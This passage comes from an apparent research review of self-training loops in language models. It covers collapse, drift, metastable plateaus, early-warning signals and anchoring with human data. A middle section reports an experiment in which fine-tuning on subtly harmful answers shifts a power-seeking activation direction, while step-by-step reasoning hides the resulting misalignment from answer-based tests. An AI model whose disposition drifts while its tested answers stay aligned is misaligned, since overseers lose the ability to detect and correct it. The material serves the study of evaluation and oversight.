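The healthy third run used a regulator that Zhang designed to act on the warning. When entropy falls, the regulator cuts the share of synthetic text in the next generation. On TinyStories it prevented collapse in all five runs and ended at a perplexity of 11.9, whereas the unregulated runs reached extremely high values. But the regulated runs used 27% synthetic text on average, and fixing the share at 27% gave a slightly better perplexity of 10.9. Randomly shuffling the regulator's schedule gave 11.6. So the benefit may come from using less synthetic text, regardless of timing. Zhang replies that nobody would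 know the right fixed share in advance and that a regulator could adapt if data quality changed. That is plausible, but these experiments didn't vary data quality.

Testing how hard the model is to repair might also reveal a hidden change. Zhang took the models from generations 2, 4, 6 and 8 of one TinyStories run and trained each further on synthetic text mixed with a little real text.

| Repair | Generation 2 | Generation 4 | Generation 6 | Generation 8 |
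|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.5% real text, 400 steps) | 63.9 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 123.9 |
| Medium (2% real text, 800 steps) | 51.3 | 45.2 | 53.5 | 61.3 |
| Strong (10% real text, 1,600 steps) | 41.4 | 36.9 | 37.6 | 38.8 |

The numbers are perplexities after the repair. The early and late models had different perplexities after the weak repair, but similar ones after the strong repair, which used about 80 times as much real text. A good score after thorough retraining therefore shows that the retraining worked, but very little about how much the model had changed beforehand.

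Zhang takes these results as evidence that lineages steadily become harder to repair. But the generation-2 model did worse than the generation-4 model at all three strengths, which doesn't quite fit a steady trend. And since collapse usually became visible at generation 6, one could probably have told the late models from the early ones by perplexity alone, before any repair. A convincing test would use several runs and compare models with equal perplexity at the start of the repair.

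All of this comes from one researcher, who worked with small models and did not state the number of seeds for the GPT-2 results. The reversal between generations 3 and 10 is too large to be noise in the test, but these results don't establish how often such a reversal happens.

### Structure that grows before it shrinks

A score can improve and then fall when training helps quickly and does harm slowly. Suppose a score starts at 60. Self-training adds 10 points in total, with half of the remaining gain arriving in each generation, but it also permanently removes 1 point per generation. The score is 65.8 after three generations, 60.0 after ten and 50.0 after twenty. An experiment would therefore show a gain, no change or a loss depending on when it stopped, even though the harm accumulates at a constant rate. In the earlier fast–slow model of honesty, the undisturbed score at least fell together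 with the disposition.

Guo and colleagues found that the match between form and meaning rose and then fell, which looks like a case of this. The pattern also appeared on COGS, a standard benchmark that tests whether a model can turn unfamiliar sentences into logical formulas, so it wasn't a quirk of one measure. Accuracy on COGS rose from 34% to 39% by generation 3, then fell to 21% by generation 10.

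Other measures moved in one direction from the start. The effective rank of the grammatical forms, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary, fell from 9.8 to 9.2 while the benchmark was improving, and reached 4.8 by generation 10. By generation 3, when both scores peaked, the construction in "said the judge" had already lost more than half its variety. Anyone tracking these measures would have seen trouble early, but they would have had to know which ones to choose, and such a small early drop in effective rank would not have alarmed many people while accuracy was going up.

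A short run would also have made the quality filter look ineffective as a remedy. By generation 3, the filter had made no clear difference to the correlation, which was 0.49 with it and 0.47 without it. At generation 10, the correlation was 0.48 with the filter and 0.31 without it.

How long the misleading phase lasts depends on the sampling method and the amount of data. The peak came at generation 2 when the models sampled their text more conservatively, and at generation 4 when they sampled more freely. With 5,000 passages per generation instead of 50,000, it came at generation 1 or 2. More data therefore delays the decline, as the copying model would suggest, but by much less than the factor of ten that model predicts.

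Guo and colleagues describe the state at generation 10 as a "well-defined attractor", mainly because all five seeds ended up close together. But their fitted curve reaches 95% of the change at generation 17, and another estimate in the paper places convergence at generation 25 to 30. Five lineages with the same recipe and starting text would also be close together while still moving toward an attractor.

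Some scores move in the wrong direction and never reverse. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) trained five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters on their own text in a continual design, for ten rounds after the original. Liu counted 17 language features, ranked by how many nested grammatical relations each needs. In GPT-2, connectives such as "however" more than doubled in frequency, and hedges such as "perhaps" rose by 44%. Question marks fell by 92%, and parentheses, simple passives and subjunctives each fell by more than half.

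By contrast, common measures of complexity increased. Sentences had deeper parse trees (5.6 levels instead of 3.8), words were longer and vocabulary was more varied. GPT-2's perplexity on its own output fell from 41.2 to 13.1, but this only measures how predictable the text is to the model that wrote it, so it would improve even if the text became worthless. In Liu's view, such averages measure how elaborate a text looks, so long chains of clauses joined by "and" and "moreover" score well.

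In the other four models, surface features still grew more than deep ones, but the deep ones didn't always decline, so the replication supports a narrower claim than the GPT-2 figures suggest. Clause-level features rose by 25% on average in Pythia-410M and fell by only 3% in Pythia-2.8B. Across all five models, the rank correlation between a feature's depth and its rate of decline was 0.54. In GPT-2 alone it was 0.37, which could be due to chance with only 17 features. When Liu trained GPT-2 on fresh human text for the same number of rounds, the correlation was 0.04, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't seem to produce the pattern.

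Liu's results have several confounds. All the prompts were declarative sentences, so the text may have drifted towards essays, where questions are rare. The detector for passives missed most of them. Exclamation marks, which don't depend on grammar, also almost disappeared from GPT-2's writing. Liu's explanation for this depends on a second factor and a threshold that one could adjust to fit many outcomes.

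Liu also disagrees with Guo and colleagues about which constructions disappear first. Guo and colleagues found that a construction's frequency predicted how long it survived, with a correlation of 0.73. Liu found frequency a much weaker predictor than depth, at 0.23 against 0.54. The two are hard to separate because many rare constructions, such as "it was the dog that barked", are also complex. Guo and colleagues tested more constructions, with five runs per condition, while Liu tested more models, and the question remains open. The answer affects which test to use, because a count of rare words would serve as a warning only if frequency matters more. If depth does, the words could all survive while the sentences around them get simpler.

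Liu's own data are evidence against using depth as an early warning. In three extra GPT-2 runs of six generations, the correlation was 0.09 to 0.18, compared with 0.42 at the same point in the main run. Liu advises against relying on depth in a single short run.

### A change that stays out of the answers

In all these cases, measuring the right part of the text eventually revealed the change. But in Kaplan's main experiment, the change hardly appears in the answers under the model's default settings, whichever answers one reads.

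Unlike most work on drift, the experiment includes a null test, in which each model answers every question twice. The model doesn't change between rounds, so the true difference is zero and any measured difference is noise. For the questions on self-interest, the rounds typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, exactly as many as expected by chance. However, the null test can't show that the questions would detect a real change, since questions insensitive to change would also pass it.

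Kaplan fine-tuned every model on the same 6,000 medical questions and varied only the share of subtly harmful answers, from none to all. Comparing each model with the one trained only on correct answers separates the effect of the harmful answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, and a setting switches this off. The table shows the change in the percentage of aligned answers about self-interest. It also shows how far the model's activations shifted along a direction associated with power-seeking, as a percentage of the shift at the full dose.

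| Harmful share | Internal reading | Answers, reasoning off | Answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | −4.7 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 49% | −15.0 | −0.9 |
| 75% | 71% | −30.4 | −1.2 |
| 90% | 94% | −36.1 | −8.7 |
| 100% | 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 |

With reasoning on, the test did not detect most of the change at doses up to 75%. More questions of the same kind would have helped little, because the 90% interval for the change at 75% was already within 3 points of zero. The change showed up when the same weights were tested with reasoning off. The first result was right in one sense, since people who use the model with reasoning on do get aligned answers, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the model's disposition hadn't changed.

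A little reasoning was enough to hide the drift. At a dose of 75%, about 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drop from 21 points to 5, even though the reasoning was often cut off in the middle. The model doesn't seem to have been disguising bad intentions, since misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of replies. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mostly changed how the model answers without reasoning, or that reasoning lets its original safety training take effect. A ceiling effect can also hide small differences, because the comparison model already gave aligned answers about 97% of the time with reasoning on, but it can't account for a 30-point difference.

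The internal readings are more sensitive than the standard scores, but they have problems. Kaplan took them with reasoning switched off, so their agreement with the answers given without reasoning is less surprising than it looks. They also respond to harmless training. Fine-tuning on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content did afterwards, yet it didn't make the model's answers about self-interest any worse. Someone who tracked this reading along a lineage, with no harmless lineage for comparison, would have raised a false alarm about training on good medical advice.

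Most doses, including those around the jump at 90%, have only one training run. Two runs at the same dose could differ by about 20% of the full shift on some internal measurements. The jump is probably real, because separate runs at 90%, 95% and 99% all show a clear drop.

The most important caveat is that the table varies dose, not time. Each row is a separate fine-tune of the same original model, and none of these models learned from another's answers. The steady internal shift is therefore not a trajectory, and the jump at 90% does not show a lineage leaving a plateau. If a lineage's disposition did move steadily in the harmful direction, though, its scores on a test with reasoning on might well stay flat for a long time and then drop.

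But the loop might also work against such a change. With reasoning on, the model would write mostly aligned answers, which would become the next generation's training data. In a continual design, training on those answers might gradually undo the hidden shift or leave it in the weights. In a restart design, the shift would vanish unless it could pass through answers that don't show it. The owl preference passed through lists of numbers in this way, and Vo and colleagues could still detect it inside the resulting models even when they removed the default system prompt and no answer mentioned an owl.

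## How large a separation of timescales makes a short experiment misleading?

The misleading runs described so far all lasted long enough for the quick changes to finish but stopped before the slow ones became visible. Whether a run is long enough therefore depends on how its length compares with the slowest relaxation time. Twenty generations are plenty if that time is three generations, and far too few if it is three hundred.

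A rough criterion follows from the formula for a simple return to a fixed point. Let N be the horizon and ε the smallest change that the test can resolve. Suppose one part of the lineage starts D_fast points from its resting value and relaxes quickly, while another starts D_slow points from its own and relaxes slowly. The run misleads when

τ_fast · ln(D_fast/ε) < N < −τ_slow · ln(1 − ε/D_slow).

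A horizon is misleading if it is long enough that the fast part has no measurable movement left, but short enough that the slow part has not yet measurably moved. If each part has 30 points to move and the test resolves 5, the lower limit is 1.8 times the fast relaxation time and the upper limit is 0.18 times the slow one. Misleading horizons therefore exist once the slow time is about ten times the fast time. With times of 2 and 20 generations, the two limits nearly coincide. With times of 2 and 200, every horizon from 4 to 36 generations is misleading, and most of the experiments on trained lineages fall in that range.

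A more sensitive test raises the ratio of slow to fast timescales needed for a short experiment to mislead. If the test can detect a change of one point instead of five, the slow timescale must be about a hundred times the fast one. This criterion assumes that both the fast and slow parts change smoothly. When a lineage leaves a basin suddenly, the analysis has to use probabilities instead.

### Two basins and their eigenvalues

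Suppose a lineage has a candid basin and a flattering one. Inside either basin its score wobbles among nearby values, with a relaxation time of two generations. In each generation it also has a 0.5% chance of crossing into the other basin. If p(t) is the probability that it is in the candid basin at generation t, then

p(t+1) = 0.995 · p(t) + 0.005 · (1 − p(t)),

which rearranges to

p(t+1) − 0.5 = 0.99 · (p(t) − 0.5).

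The factor 0.99 is an eigenvalue of this Markov chain. In a chain with more states, the probabilities after t generations are typically the long-run probabilities plus several deviations, each of which has its own eigenvalue λ and shrinks by that factor every generation. Setting λ^t equal to exp(−t/τ) gives the relaxation time of each deviation:

τ = −1/ln λ.

| Process | Eigenvalue | Relaxation time | Left after 10 generations | Left after 300 generations |
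|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing within a basin | 0.607 | 2 | 0.7% | practically none |
| Crossing between basins | 0.99 | 99.5 | 90% | 5% |

Mathematicians look for a gap between the eigenvalues close to 1 and the rest. *Transition manifolds of complex metastable systems* (2017) states the usual condition that the distance from 1 to the last slow eigenvalue must be much smaller than the distance from that eigenvalue to the next. Here the distances are 0.01 and 0.38. According to *Data-driven Reduction of Transfer Operators for Particle Clustering Dynamics* (2026), such a gap means that the states fall into groups that mix rapidly within themselves and rarely exchange probability with each other.

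Measuring less often doesn't change the relaxation time. If the score is tested only every fifth generation, the measured eigenvalue is 0.99⁵, or 0.951, and the relaxation time is −5/ln 0.951, which is again 99.5 generations. If the estimate changes with the interval, the score probably doesn't capture the whole state.

The mean exit time is 200 generations, twice the relaxation time, because crossings in both directions help to even out the probabilities. If lineages rarely came back, the two times would be almost equal. *Metastability and low lying spectra in reversible Markov chains* proves a precise version of this for certain chains whose long-run behaviour looks the same forwards and backwards in time, a symmetry that a training loop need not have.

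If researchers run three candid lineages for ten generations each, the chance that none of them crosses is 0.995³⁰, or 86%. When none crosses, every score fluctuates around a steady value and recovers from small pushes within a few generations, and all three runs agree. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crossing, the researchers would need about 600 lineage-generations, for example sixty lineages of ten generations.

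Even a lucky crossing would not give them the right timescale. Researchers who simulate proteins face the same problem, since they often have many short simulations of a molecule that changes shape very rarely. Sinitskiy and Pande (2017), in *Theoretical restrictions on longest implicit timescales in Markov state models*, derived a formula for the slowest timescale that such pooled data can show. For simple chains with rare crossings, the estimate in steps is about

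2s(1 − s) · N/k,

where N is here the total number of observed steps, s is the share of them spent in the rarer basin and k is the number of crossings. With 30 steps and one crossing, the estimate is at most 15 generations, and with no crossing there is no finite estimate at all. The true value of 99.5 cannot come out of this experiment. As Sinitskiy and Pande conclude, the slowest timescale that one can estimate is of roughly the same order as the total amount of sampling, although it can exceed the length of any single run.

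### What thirty quiet lineage-generations exclude

A flat result still puts an upper bound on the exit rate. If lineages leave the plateau at a constant rate of h per generation, the chance of seeing no exit in 30 lineage-generations is (1 − h)³⁰. This falls to 5% when h is 9.5%, so the researchers can reject any higher rate at 95% confidence. That only rules out average stays shorter than about 10.5 generations. Lowering the bound to 1% per generation would take about 300 lineage-generations without an exit, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

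The bound treats three lineages of ten generations as equivalent to one lineage of thirty, which is valid only if the risk per generation is constant. Suppose the risk starts at 0.1% per generation and doubles every ten generations, perhaps because an unmeasured quantity is slowly building up. There is then a 96% chance that all three lineages pass ten generations without an exit. By generation 70 the risk is 12.8% per generation, which is above the supposed bound, and only about 14% of lineages are still on the plateau.

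More lineages of the same length would not help much. With thirty, there would still be a 64% chance of seeing no exit, and the researchers would then report an upper bound of 1% per generation on the risk of exit. That bound would hold for the average risk over the first ten generations but would be too low by more than a factor of ten at the seventieth. The problem is worse for a ghost, because with little noise the risk is practically zero until nearly all the lineages leave together.

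For steady drift, the calculation is different. Suppose the judge adds independent noise of 5 points to every score, and a straight line fitted to ten scores comes out exactly level. The standard error of its slope is

5/√(Σ(t − t̄)²) = 5/√82.5 = 0.55 points per generation,

where t̄ is the average generation number. The researchers must also estimate the noise from the same ten scores, so the 95% margin is about 2.3 standard errors. They cannot exclude a drift of about 1.3 points per generation in either direction. Twenty generations reduce this to about 0.4. A drift of 0.4 sounds negligible, but over a hundred generations it would come to 40 points.

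Here, lengthening a run improves precision far more than adding lineages. A single lineage has to run for about 78 generations to exclude a drift of 5 points per hundred generations. Reaching the same precision with ten-generation lineages takes about 470 of them and sixty times as many rounds of training.

This advantage depends on the noise coming from the judge, whose error in one generation doesn't affect the next. In the copying model, the noise is in the lineage itself, and each generation passes its sampling errors on. Take again the lineage that learns from 1,000 answers per generation and starts with 90% flattering ones. In ten generations the expected fraction falls by 0.008, while random copying errors spread individual lineages by 0.042. For the fall to equal two standard errors of the average, the number of lineages must be

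(2 · 0.042/0.008)²,

or about 115 before rounding the inputs. Even then the experiment would detect the drift only about half the time, because the measured average has its own luck. An 80% chance of detection takes about 225 lineages.

Running these lineages for 100 generations would reduce the number needed from 115 to about 14, but the total number of training rounds would rise slightly, from 1,150 to 1,400. The drift grows roughly in proportion to time and the random spread only with its square root, so the reduction in lineages roughly offsets the longer runs. Guo and colleagues had five lineages per condition and Vo and colleagues had three. Both had too few to detect a pull this weak in ten generations, even with perfect measurement.

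### A generation is not a fixed amount of time

All these figures count generations, and a generation can be almost any amount of training. Guo and colleagues trained on 50,000 passages three times in each generation, so ten generations came to 1.5 million passages, counting repeats. Twenty generations of preference training on 100 pairs each come to 2,000 pairs. The second run has twice as many generations but far fewer training examples.

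The best measure of time depends partly on the design. In a continual design, changes stay in the weights, so the number of training steps, together with the learning rate, may predict drift better than the number of generations. Splitting one generation into two shorter ones would double the generation count without necessarily moving the model any further. In a restart design, training steps do not add up across generations, so drift depends on how many times the dataset has passed through a model and how much was lost each time.

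The gap between small and large datasets is wider when relaxation time is measured in examples instead of generations. In the copying model, the relaxation time is about 5.5 generations with 10 examples per generation, and about 500 generations with 1,000. That is about 55 examples in the first case and 500,000 in the second, so the relaxation time in examples grows roughly with the square of the dataset's size. If a laboratory makes its experiment ten times larger by enlarging each dataset, but runs the same number of generations, it will see about a tenth as much of the slow process.

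### Limits without rates

A short experiment may end before a training loop reaches its long-run behavior. Several recent theorems describe that behavior for loops in which people choose which outputs to keep, but they help with a finite experiment only if they also establish how fast the loop gets there.

In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study a loop with two curators. The Owner, who stands for the developer, selects outputs for training. The Public then selects which of the new model's outputs to share, and these join the pool of data. They prove that when the curators agree on what is best, everything else disappears. When the curators partly agree, only what both rank highest survives. When they disagree completely, only those of the Owner's favourites that the Public likes most remain.

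The bounds have the form C · exp(−c · t), where C and c are positive constants whose values the theorems do not give. Over ten generations, the bound falls by more than 99% if c = 0.5 and by 1% if c = 0.001, and the theorem holds in both cases. The analysis also assumes that every new model matches its curated data perfectly, with no training error or noise.

When curators disagree, there are two such constants, one for the Owner's influence and one for the Public's, and Falahati and colleagues expect the Public's influence to be slower. If the constants were 0.5 and 0.01, then after ten generations the first process would be more than 99% complete and the second less than 10%. An observer who ended the experiment there would mistake the Public's slow influence for almost no influence.

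Their experiments provide some rates. In a toy version, with points on a plane in place of texts, the distributions concentrated within 100 iterations. In a version with GPT-2, where the curators cared only about the length of a response, the model reached four words within ten iterations when the curators agreed on that length. When they disagreed, the responses settled at around four words. The paper gives the Owner's preferred range in that case as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so it is unclear whether this result fits the theorem. A small model can also learn sentence length quickly, and a disposition such as honesty may change on a different timescale.

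*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives more explicit rates. In its setup, users choose one of K candidate outputs, each with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward. The users' preferences then drift toward what the generative model produces. Without outside data, an output that starts with a large enough advantage eventually takes over completely.

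Their proof guarantees that, with two candidates and a sharpness setting of 1, a reward gap of 0.1 (rewards run from −1 to 1) reduces the odds of the worse output by at least 1.1% per generation, so the relaxation time is at most 88 generations. This bound is conservative. When nearly all outputs are already of the better kind, a direct calculation gives a reduction of 5% per generation and a relaxation time of about 20 generations. For a gap of 0.01, the same calculation gives about 200 generations. More candidates make selection faster.

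The takeover theorem also applies to fewer lineages than its description suggests. With two candidates, the same sharpness and a reward gap of 0.1, it applies only if the winning output makes up more than 99.4% of the model's initial output. Lineages where that share is smaller may well reach the same outcome, but the theorem does not cover them.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that a loop with curation and no outside data converges, but that a small change in the rewards can drastically change the limit. Two kinds of answer both survive if they are equally popular, but if one has an advantage of 0.001, it eventually replaces the other. With two candidates per choice, the losing kind disappears with a relaxation time of about 2,000 generations, so an experiment of ten generations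 would look the same with or without the advantage.

### Is a long plateau good enough?

A developer may reply that none of this matters, because nobody plans to run a loop forever. If the plan is for twenty generations and the trait lasts that long, it makes no practical difference whether a basin holds the trait there or the trait is leaving too slowly to notice.

Someone who copies a model three times with one fixed recipe, and has already watched many such lineages hold steady for three generations, does not need an attractor. But a few flat runs are weak evidence that the next lineage will keep the trait for twenty generations. If three lineages out of three have lasted twenty generations, the chance that a fourth will do so could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. This bound assumes only that the fourth lineage is of the same kind as the first three, not that the risk is constant.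 It takes 59 successes out of 59 to show that the chance is at least 95%.

The next lineage is also rarely trained in exactly the same way. Developers change models, datasets and learning rates, and exit times can be extremely sensitive to these changes. In the earlier example of a learner that follows the majority of its fifteen examples, a language lasts about 30,000 generations when one example in ten is misleading, but only about 240 when one in five is. Both settings would produce a flawless plateau in nearly any experiment of twenty generations. A developer who relied on the first setting and drifted into the second would shorten the plateau's lifetime by more than 99% without any sign in the scores.

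An attractor with a strong restoring force is less fragile in one respect, because a modest change in the recipe usually moves the resting point only a little and leaves the force in place. In a metastable state, such a change can still sharply shorten the exit time, so it matters what supplies the force and whether the developer can control it.

### Anchoring with outside data

One source of restoring force is under the developer's control. Every generation can train partly on data from outside the loop, such as human-written text. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give the simplest version. If P is the distribution of the outside data, Q(t) is the distribution of the model's outputs and α is the outside share, then

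Q(t+1) = α · P + (1 − α) · Q(t).

The gap between the model and the outside data, whatever its cause, is multiplied by 1 − α in each generation, so the relaxation time is −1/ln(1 − α). This is about 10 generations for a share of 10%, 100 for 1% and 1,000 for 0.1%. All three lineages have the same attractor, in the full sense of the term, but over twenty generations the lineage with a 10% share closes 88% of the gap and the one with a 0.1% share closes 2%.

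Finite samples add noise that the anchor must counteract. Suppose each generation learns from 1,000 answers and 90% of the outside answers are honest. If outside answers make up 10% of the total, the honest fraction in the lineage settles around 0.90 and fluctuates by about 0.02. If they make up 0.1%, the honest fraction fluctuates by about 0.17, because one outside answer per generation can hardly correct the sampling errors. Zenil and colleagues derive a related condition, that the error vanishes only if the number of outside examples per generation grows without limit.

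Other pressures on the lineage can also work against an anchor. Suppose 10% of outside answers flatter the user, the lineage also starts at 10%, and users choose between two answers at a time. When exactly one of the two flatters, they pick the flattering one 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to the reward gap of 0.1 used above. In a version of the curated loop with fixed preferences and no sampling noise, the share of flattering answers then changes as follows.

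| Outside data | Relaxation time without curation | Flattering answers, generation 10 | Flattering answers, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 13% | 16% |
| 1% | 99.5 | 15% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 15% | 98% |

After ten generations the three recipes are within about two percentage points of each other, so an experimenter who compared them then would see no reason to use the extra outside data. By generation 100, however, the lineage with 1% outside data would be at about 75%, while the one with 10% would have been close to its final level for a long time.

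The theorems on anchored loops require much larger shares of outside data. Zhao and colleagues prove that, with K candidates per choice, the loop is a contraction if the outside share exceeds 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for two candidates and 90% for ten. In a contraction, any two starting points move closer together in every generation. The sensitivity bound used by Wei and colleagues is stricter. At a sharpness of 1, it guarantees a contraction only when the model's own output makes up less than about 0.7% of the training data. Both conditions are sufficient for any set of rewards. In the flattery example, any positive outside share produces a single attractor, but the share must be fairly large to keep that attractor near the outside data.

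Training can retain old data without being anchored by it. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of using data over repeated rounds of training. The first replaced all earlier data with the latest model's output. The second accumulated all real and synthetic data and trained on the whole pool. The third accumulated data in the same way but trained each model on a fixed-size sample of the pool, as a developer with a limited computing budget might.

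When Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters were fine-tuned for ten iterations, error on real data rose if new synthetic data replaced the old data but stayed stable if the data accumulated, even though the share of real data kept shrinking. Simpler statistical models showed the same contrast over 100 iterations. When each iteration trained on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, error grew more slowly than under replacement and typically levelled off, at a higher value than under full accumulation.

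The difference can be calculated for the simplest case, fitting a bell curve to its own samples. With 100 samples per generation, the expected squared error of the mean under replacement grows by 1% of the original variance each generation, so it equals that variance after 100 generations. *A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) likewise refers to a linear divergence in variance for Gaussian models trained without real data. Under accumulation, the limit that Kazdan and colleagues derive comes to 1.6% of the original variance, however long the loop runs.

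A theorem shows that this plateau is permanent, but it has no restoring force. Each new batch imitates the current pool, and adding a batch that matches the pool's average leaves that average unchanged. The pool becomes harder to change as it grows because each new batch makes up a smaller share of it. If a faulty model adds one bad batch to a pool of ten, the next model learns from a pool in which 1 part in 11 is bad. It seems to recover at once by about 91%, but the remaining 9% never goes away. Accumulation therefore gives a developer who wants only a long plateau a sound reason to expect one, but it preserves errors that have entered the pool as well as it preserves the original data.

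Kazdan and colleagues also tested whether the number of real examples or their share matters more, by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B on many mixtures. Both affected the error on real text. After suitable transformations, the number alone explained 59% of the variation and the share alone 34%. This fits the simple model, in which the share sets the strength of the pull from outside data and the number of examples sets how much noise that pull must overcome. However, the experiment used a single round of training, so it does not measure a restoring force.

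A fixed share of outside data can also make the return from a displacement fast enough to observe in a short experiment. At a 10% share, a run of 30 generations covers about three relaxation times, and 96% of a displacement should disappear if the simple model is right. At 0.1%, only 3% would disappear in the same run, too little for a judge with a margin of five points to detect. But the outside data restore only the behaviour they contain, much as safety training on chat-like prompts left misalignment in agentic tasks.

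## Which experiments can tell an attractor from a long transient?

When a fixed share of the training data comes from outside the lineage, an experimenter can calculate the restoring force in advance. For most lineages, nobody knows whether such a force exists, and observing a plateau for longer is a slow way to find out. Experimenters learn more by starting lineages from different initial conditions, running many copies, changing the training recipe, or comparing measurements over different intervals.

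### Start on both sides

Suppose a trait has stayed near 60 points for twenty generations. The experimenter prepares one dataset that trains a model to score 45 and another that trains it to score 75, then starts several lineages from each with the same recipe. If 60 is an attractor and both starting points lie in its basin, the low lineages rise and the high ones fall until they meet, and they stay there. In the restoring loop, where a displacement halves each generation, after five generations the 30-point gap has shrunk to less than one point. In the slowly departing loop, both groups have moved down after twenty generations, from 75 to 69 and from 45 to 44.

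Starting lineages on only one side of a plateau can mislead. In the earlier example of a ghost centred on 50, a lineage that starts at 40 climbs to 44 in five generations, which looks like a recovery towards 50, but one that starts at 60 moves further away, to 71.

The groups should also converge on internal measures and on prompts that the loop doesn't use, because groups with matching scores can still have different dispositions. Saddles are another reason to measure widely. Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross (2015), in *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks*, argue that escapes from saddles are frequent in systems with many variables. Near a saddle, a displacement in an attracting direction shrinks just as it would near an attractor, so the experimenter has to displace several traits to have a chance of finding a displacement that grows.

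If the groups don't meet, 60 may still be an attractor with a basin too narrow to include 45 or 75, and the next step is to try a smaller displacement. If they do meet in a restart design, the original model may have brought them together, so the result is only weak evidence about a continual design.

### Wait for the exits

A metastable state passes the two-sided test because it reverses small displacements. To find out whether lineages eventually escape, the experimenter has to run many copies and record the generation in which each one leaves. The risk of escape over a barrier is constant, so the standard deviation of the exit times is about equal to their mean. It is about a third of the mean for the saddle with 5% growth and almost zero for a ghost with little noise. If no copies leave, the state could be a permanent attractor or a metastable state behind a very high barrier, so this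 design can reveal a metastable state but can't rule one out.

These ratios mean little until most lineages have left, but the timing of even a few exits helps. If 4 of 20 lineages leave within fifty generations and the risk of leaving is constant, each exit is almost equally likely to come at any point in the run. The chance that all four come in the last ten generations is less than 1 in 600. Such a cluster would therefore suggest a ghost, a saddle or a slow change in something unmeasured.

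### Look for warning signs

Recognising an exit before it happens would allow shorter experiments. The usual method relies on *critical slowing down*. When a gradual change in conditions weakens a restoring force, displacements take longer to fade, so each score resembles the previous one more closely and the effects of random shocks accumulate. If a fraction a of a displacement survives each generation and every generation adds noise of variance s², successive scores have correlation a and variance s²/(1 − a²). As a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples.

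*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) explains that the method needs noise much faster than the relaxation, and relaxation much faster than the change in conditions. The measurement must also pick up the direction in which the force is weakening. The paper analyses a score that mixes this direction with a stable one. For one choice of rates, its formula implies that the variance of a score of the weakening direction alone has risen by 50% once the system is 56% of the way to the tipping point. If the stable direction adds noise ten times as strong, the variance doesn't rise by 50% until the system is 99.98% of the way there. A judge's rating of one trait could easily mix directions like this.

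A system can escape a stable state by chance, without any weakening of the restoring force. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated an animal population under constant conditions, and it died out by chance in 266 of 1,000 runs. When they looked back at those runs, many had rising variance and autocorrelation before the collapse, although the restoring force had never changed. A population that escapes by chance must do so through a quick series of steps in one direction, which looks like the slowing down that a weakening force would cause.

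In a follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) found the same pattern before large excursions in a system with only one stable state. They note that the wait for an excursion of size L under noise σ grows like exp(L²/σ²), while the excursion's duration grows only like ln(L/σ). Raising L/σ from 3 to 4 makes the wait about 1,100 times longer and the excursion about 26% longer. Any warning therefore arrives when the exit is already under way, and a lineage that shows it may still turn back. An experiment that also keeps the lineages that stayed avoids the error of studying only those that left.

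The signals can also fail when conditions do change. Titus and Gelbaum (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, explain that variance and autocorrelation fall before the exit if a basin narrows and its sides steepen. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found collapses in simple ecological models that the common indicators missed. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, describe classes of systems that always show the signals and never tip. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that the signals failed to predict the collapse of honey bee colonies in the field.

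Warning methods should be compared at the same false-alarm rate. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (Mullett, 2026) accepted a method only if it raised an alarm in 3% to 7% of control cases. No method met this requirement on stock-market data or in a replay of film recommendations to about 40,000 users. On the stock-market data, the method that came closest, based on autocorrelation, raised alarms in 5 of 38 control periods (13%) and in only 1 of 16 periods with a crash. Mullett's own detector never raised an alarm at its planned setting.

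The requirement also excludes methods with too few false alarms. In the film data, one method flagged 1.4% of the controls and 11% of the events, which is weak but better than chance. For language models, Mullett only read perplexities off published graphs and checked whether they moved in the expected direction, so the benchmark gives no false-alarm rate for lineages.

### Change the amount of data

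The size of each generation's dataset affects a plateau very differently depending on what causes the plateau. The table applies the earlier formulas to a plateau that lasts 200 generations on average, assuming 2% growth per generation at the saddle.

| Cause of the plateau | Half the data | Original data | Twice the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful copying, weak pull | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Barrier | about 30 | 200 | about 9,000 |
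| Saddle | about 180 | 200 | about 220 |
| Ghost with little noise | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Halving the dataset is the more useful change in a short experiment because it makes most exits from a plateau happen sooner. If the trait is at a true attractor, it should stay at about the same level with any of these datasets, though the size of its fluctuations should change.

This design fails if the dataset's size affects more than the noise. Fewer examples usually mean fewer training steps, which can move the attractor, so the experimenter should repeat the smaller dataset until the number of steps matches. The effect of changing the learning rate is harder to interpret because it depends on the design. In a continual design, halving the rate should make a steady drift in the weights take about twice as many generations. In a restart design, halving the rate also leaves each new model closer to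 the original, so a copied trait may fade sooner.

### Speed the process up

In accelerated life testing, engineers estimate whether a component will last twenty years by running it at high temperature, where it fails in weeks, and extrapolating to normal use. Small datasets could similarly shorten a lineage's transients.

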